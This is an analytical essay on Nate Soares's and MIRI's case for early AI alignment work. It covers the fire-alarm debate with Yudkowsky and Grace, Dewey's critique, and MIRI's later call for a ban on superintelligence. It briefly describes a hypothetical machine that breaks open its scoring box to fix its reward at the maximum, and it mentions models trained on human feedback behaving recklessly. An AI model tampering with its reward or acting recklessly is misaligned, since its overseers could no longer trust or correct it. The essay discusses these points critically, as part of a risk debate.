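An interview from three years later supports the idea that he meant AI. In *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018), Soares told the magazine Nautilus that in about 2012 he came across arguments that AI able to do new science could do enormous good "if well-aligned". He described alignment research as making sure people can "reliably aim those capabilities" at the problems they want solved. The hidden weapons fit this description well, as a technology that might defeat death but that people don't yet know how to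 aim. This is still an inference, because Soares doesn't confirm it in the post or the interview. If it is right, AI in the story is the weapon rather than the dragon, and the passage expresses hope as well as a warning.

A reader who knows MIRI can also read AI into passages where Soares didn't mean it. In *Reflections* (2015), a speech for a non-religious winter solstice gathering, he said that people are "subject to the whim of a machine we created unwittingly". The machine is human civilization, judging by his speech for the previous year's gathering, *This is a Dawn* (2014). There he describes seven billion people as a machine heading for a cliff, and says that they can still change its course.

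In the 2014 speech, Soares worried that humanity might reach the stars but leave behind "the things that were truly valuable", a fear that resembles his argument about AI. A universe full of stamps would be an extreme case. But the speech is mostly about poverty, disease and death, and he doesn't name any technology as the threat.

### Malice and the broom

Brian Gallagher, who interviewed Soares by email for Nautilus, began the article with a blog post Soares had written the year before, but doesn't say which site it appeared on. In the post, Soares recalled that as a boy, when he saw people do things he would have done only out of malice, he assumed they were malicious. He stopped once he learned how much people differ. He connected the mistake with the "typical mind" fallacy, the assumption that other minds work like one's own.

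Gallagher then turned to the belief that AI will naturally be on our side. He made this connection himself, but it fits Soares's argument. Optimists who expect a clever machine to be kind are imagining a mind like a decent person's, while people who expect a Terminator are imagining a hateful one. Soares preferred the example of Mickey's enchanted broom, which wrecks the workshop without any ill will toward him.

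In the interview, Soares also described capable AI in general terms that resemble the stamp collector. Such a system is very good at finding sequences of actions that produce a certain outcome, and in complicated situations it needs an accurate model of the world to do so. Soares separated two difficulties in aiming it. The first is finding a goal whose results people would actually like, which is where Mickey failed. The second, which he considered more important, is getting a powerful system to pursue the chosen goal.

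## Why start work before the danger is certain?

In July 2015, the same month Soares set out his four claims, MIRI published his essay "MIRI's Approach". It explains how a few researchers could do useful work on machines that nobody yet knew how to build. MIRI chose problems that would remain even if the challenge were far simpler, and Soares wanted researchers to solve them in principle before anyone tried to build a practical system.

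### Theory before engineering

Soares sorted the open problems in AI by imagining unlimited computing power. Some problems would then be easy. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture, asks a question about it and scores the answer. A powerful enough computer could do well without any insight into pictures:

1. It lists every possible program up to a certain length and treats each one as a guess about how the box works.
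2. It throws out the programs that don't match what the box has done so far.
3. It gives the answer that the remaining programs predict will score highest, and puts more weight on the simpler programs.

The box has to be indestructible because the highest-scoring plan might otherwise be to break it open and fix the score at the maximum.

Soares's diamond-making machine is harder to design because it has no box to give it a score. It would have to identify diamonds in its own model of the world, and still recognise them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI chose problems like this one if mathematicians could start on them straight away, ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them, and people couldn't safely leave them to a machine.

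Chess shows how Soares expected this to help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He argued that it had to be a hoax, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, and no chess move does. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards, assuming that its opponent always picks the reply worst for the computer. It would choose a move that let the opponent force only a draw over one that let the opponent force a win.

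No computer can search the whole game, but the designers of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion almost half a century later, used a version of Shannon's ideas that needed less computation. Someone who knew only what Poe knew couldn't have written even a bad chess program. Soares thought AI researchers were in Poe's position on alignment. He also mentioned Alan Turing, who helped develop a theory of computation before practical computers existed.

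Soares picked successful cases, and the rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning, a definition that alignment lacks. Engineers have also often built things without a theory. They had working steam engines long before physicists understood thermodynamics, and learned partly from boilers that exploded. Soares could accept that history, because he thought trial and error would be too dangerous with a superintelligence.

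One reader suggested testing for safety much earlier, on a population of childlike AIs, and keeping the safest designs as they became more intelligent. The reader also thought modern machine learning was a mass of approximations too complicated for formal analysis. Soares replied that people could have said the same about the expert systems of the 1970s, which ran on handwritten rules, until Judea Pearl and others found better tools in probability theory. He expected a programmer from the future to be able to explain how a general AI builds its picture of the world. He wondered whether the reader instead expected the programmer to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", which is close to what the builder of a language model would say today.

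### Advice for people who are unsure

In "Confidence all the way up", a post from *Replacing Guilt*, Soares explains why people find him so sure of himself when he is usually the first to admit doubt. He says he covers each doubt with confidence at a higher level. If he doubts a claim, he trusts his analysis. If he doubts the analysis, he trusts his way of reasoning, and if he doubts that too, he trusts his friends to notice his mistakes. If all of those fail, he accepts that he will fail too. He says that "the correct response to uncertainty is not to proceed at half speed".

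"Recklessness" describes the visitors to an entrepreneurship club that Soares ran at university. Some were naive and excited about half-formed ideas. Others were good programmers with decent ideas who knew their odds too well to commit. Soares advises people to keep a clear view of the odds, work as hard as they can on the best path they see, and switch as soon as a better one appears. He also tells readers in a fragile state of mind to consider ignoring the post.

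Both posts are about personal motivation, and neither contains an estimate of the risk from AI. The evidence for their advice is informal. Soares reports that eight of the ten most competent people he has met have this kind of confidence, but he chose the ten himself, and he may never have noticed confident people who failed.

The advice would even be dangerous if AI developers followed it in their work. Soares tells readers to try not to break anything vital, but to fix it and keep moving if they do. That makes sense for someone who can recover from a bad year, but he argues that humanity might not get to fix its mistake with AI.

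### The room that filled with smoke

Yudkowsky made a separate case for starting early, based on an experiment about how people react to signs of danger. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill out a questionnaire in a room, let in what looked like smoke, and varied who else was there.

| People in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students reported the smoke |
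| Three students | Someone reported it in 38% of groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students reported it |

If three students had each behaved as they would alone, the chance that at least one of them reported the smoke would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Someone actually reported it in only three of the eight groups, or about 38%, which is a very large gap even for such a small sample. Of the 24 students in all eight groups, only one reported it within the first four minutes.

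Yudkowsky thinks each student was afraid of looking panicky and tried to appear calm, which made the danger look less serious to everyone else. Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people who see others looking calm don't interpret the smoke as dangerous in the first place. The difference matters for AI because embarrassed people may need courage or permission to act, but people who have misread the situation need better evidence.

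### No alarm for AI

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) gave the conclusion of Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which was that readers could act despite their uncertainty or wait until it was too late to help much. The essay argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of a working general AI would serve as such an alarm for AI risk, and that every earlier sign would be open to dispute.

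He supported this with examples from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People far from the leading project know even less than Wright or Fermi did. Researchers also judge a task's difficulty by their present tools, but a student may be able to do it in a week with the tools available five years later.

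At a conference, after several well-known AI researchers had agreed that general AI was far away, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Within a few months, the best score rose from between 50% and 60% to about 70%, which didn't disprove the prediction but made it look much less safe.

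Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines could do every job gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. Others were asked a similar question, when machines could do every task, and gave even odds of it happening within 44 years. Yudkowsky took this difference as a sign that the researchers had no real forecast. But as a commenter pointed out, the people who gave the longer estimate had first answered questions about several particular occupations, so the order of the questions may explain some of the gap.

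These examples show only that experts are sometimes surprised. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when something really was fifty years away. But their situation felt the same to them either way, he argued, so the feeling that something is far off is weak evidence. He answered people who prefer to wait with a comparison from Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would put off thinking about it.

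The comparison assumes that someone has already seen the ship. An imaginary danger has no fire alarm either, so the absence of an alarm can't show that a danger is real. The case for starting early still depends on Soares's four claims, or similar ones.

Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of when general AI will arrive and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, they were probably worried about other people's opinions rather than the date.

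### "Seeing the Smoke"

Jacob Falkovich applied the same experiment to COVID-19 in "Seeing the Smoke", a blog post he published in late February 2020, when many Americans still saw the virus as a distant problem. Falkovich belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of people around LessWrong who try to reason more accurately. He argued that people were waiting for social approval to prepare, and he offered to be the first to get up. He told readers they had his permission to stock up on food and medicine and to decide in advance when they would stay at home.

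He thought people also had trouble with exponential growth. By his account, cases outside the country of origin were doubling every five days. At that rate, 100 cases become 6,400 in a month, so an outbreak can look harmless until shortly before it becomes a disaster.

A British government adviser later credited the essay. One reader in Australia wrote that it had persuaded them to stock up and take their child out of school before the schools closed. Other people came to doubt that the rationalists had been early, and Falkovich's own timeline partly supports that doubt. The World Health Organization had declared a global emergency weeks before, and the stock market fell 7% in the week he was writing, though he had already sold a tenth of his shares.

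Another reader questioned whether he had escaped social pressure, since worrying about a danger isn't strange in a community where many people already worry about it. A student may ignore real smoke when the actors on either side stay calm, but may also run from steam if they look frightened. The reader's point applies equally to MIRI and its supporters.

### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), who runs the research project AI Impacts, agreed that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she thought Yudkowsky was wrong about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. She suspected that alarms mostly work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or giving an order that someone in authority will enforce.

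According to Grace, people usually deal with a danger by talking about it. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried as it learns more. People have also acted on several large risks without a single event that convinced everyone. Biologists grew concerned about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and eventually held a conference at Asilomar. Worry about the ozone layer started with a few scientists, and bans on the chemicals that damage it followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences.

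Grace didn't think this process was healthy enough. She recommended that people correct for their fear of embarrassment, and that institutions write cautious rules long before an emergency, when proposing them doesn't make anyone look frightened. She denied that the lack of a future alarm was enough reason to act for someone who otherwise had good reason to do nothing about AI.

One commenter accepted that alarms are rare and said that this was the problem, citing the pandemic, the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and global warming as cases in which people had failed to act together in time. Another doubted that Grace had shown much concern about AI among researchers. Grace's evidence was that a typical researcher gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but the commenter argued that such a person might still not take the risk seriously.

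A third thought that a group of participants without actors would leave if an alarm rang. Someone replied by citing the low reporting rates from 1968, but those came from rooms with smoke and no alarm, so they don't settle the question.

The list of disasters shows that gradual concern can arrive too late, but not that people are paralysed until an alarm rings. Grace had already conceded that they respond too slowly. Whether a slow response is good enough depends on the danger. Countries could ban a chemical after it had begun to damage the ozone layer, but Soares thinks people may not get a second attempt with superintelligence.

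Events since 2017 have given some support to both accounts. Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before general AI arrived, sceptics would still point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about the danger, as he predicted. But public concern has grown as the evidence has. Soares said in 2023 that wider awareness had opened new political possibilities, which is much closer to Grace's account.

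### Dewey's doubts about the theory

Starting early helps only if researchers work on something useful. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined MIRI's agent foundations research. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for MIRI's approach, but the only argument they found persuasive was the simple one that people who don't understand what they are building will make mistakes, and that with advanced AI even small mistakes could be disastrous.

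Dewey put the chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, if it reached maturity while others did little alignment work. When he allowed for other research, his figure fell to about 10%. He had three main reasons:

- He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to fix or avoid a problem in a real AI system. He thought the theory would be especially hard to apply if advanced AI came soon, since it would then probably resemble existing machine learning.
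- Few AI researchers were enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical research.
- He saw more promise in training AI systems to reason as people do, from human examples and feedback.

The lack of enthusiasm is the weakest of these. Dewey thought MIRI had also made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, yet most professional philosophers had taken little interest in it. He blamed this on social and communication problems, though he had reasons to think the computer scientists had understood what they were reviewing.

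His other two reasons have aged well. Developers built today's language models by training large networks on human writing and then on human feedback, without the theory that MIRI wanted. Soares had hoped to find methods that would be useful "no matter what architecture early intelligent machines take on", but so far they have had little influence on how companies build AI. The companies' own methods are not reliably safe, since the security incidents of 2026 show that models trained on human feedback can still behave recklessly. A 10% chance of significant help was a reasonable bet for a team of three or four people, but much too low for anyone to rely on as the main plan.

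### From research to a ban

In 2018 Soares announced that MIRI had begun new lines of research and would keep most of the results private. At the end of 2020 the institute reported that this work had largely failed, since neither Soares nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

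In their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky call for an international ban on building superintelligence. Governments would gather the most advanced computer chips in places that inspectors could monitor. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest limiting anyone outside that system to about eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw research into more efficient ways of building powerful AI, and they accept that countries might have to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

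Soares has also urged people who work on AI policy to concede less. He argued in an online discussion that someone can be unsure whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90% and still be confident that the world would be better off if development stopped. A politician who hears only about the uncertainty won't learn about that confidence. This argument applies "Confidence all the way up" to politics. It also fits "Recklessness", which recommends switching to a better path as soon as one appears.

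The ban follows fairly naturally from the 2015 essay. If people need the theory before they build the machine, and the theory isn't ready, they should stop building it. Soares could add that researchers ran out of time because too few started early. But MIRI's lack of success doesn't prove that alignment is as hard as he thinks. The institute may have chosen the wrong problems, as Dewey suspected, and a larger team might only have made more progress on a theory nobody could use.

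Soares's reasons for starting early applied to politics as much as to mathematics, because treaties take years to negotiate. Yet he wrote in 2015 that although the danger was "also a global coordination problem", MIRI would not focus on that part. MIRI had moved away from public outreach in 2013 and made it a priority again only after language models had made many people nervous. It could hardly have won support for a ban in 2015, but it might have used the following years to prepare one.

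A ban also needs much stronger evidence than a research programme. MIRI's budget in 2015 was about $1 million. At $5,000 per life, the figure from Soares's button example, a charity could have saved 200 people with that money. To save as many lives on average, MIRI needed to reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill eight billion people by one in 40 million. Nobody can measure so small a change, but Soares clearly needed little certainty to justify a few salaries. A worldwide ban would delay medical and scientific advances that could save many lives, and enforcing it could start a war. To justify a ban, Soares has to show that disaster is likely and that less drastic measures wouldn't prevent it, not just that the danger might be real and someone should look into it.
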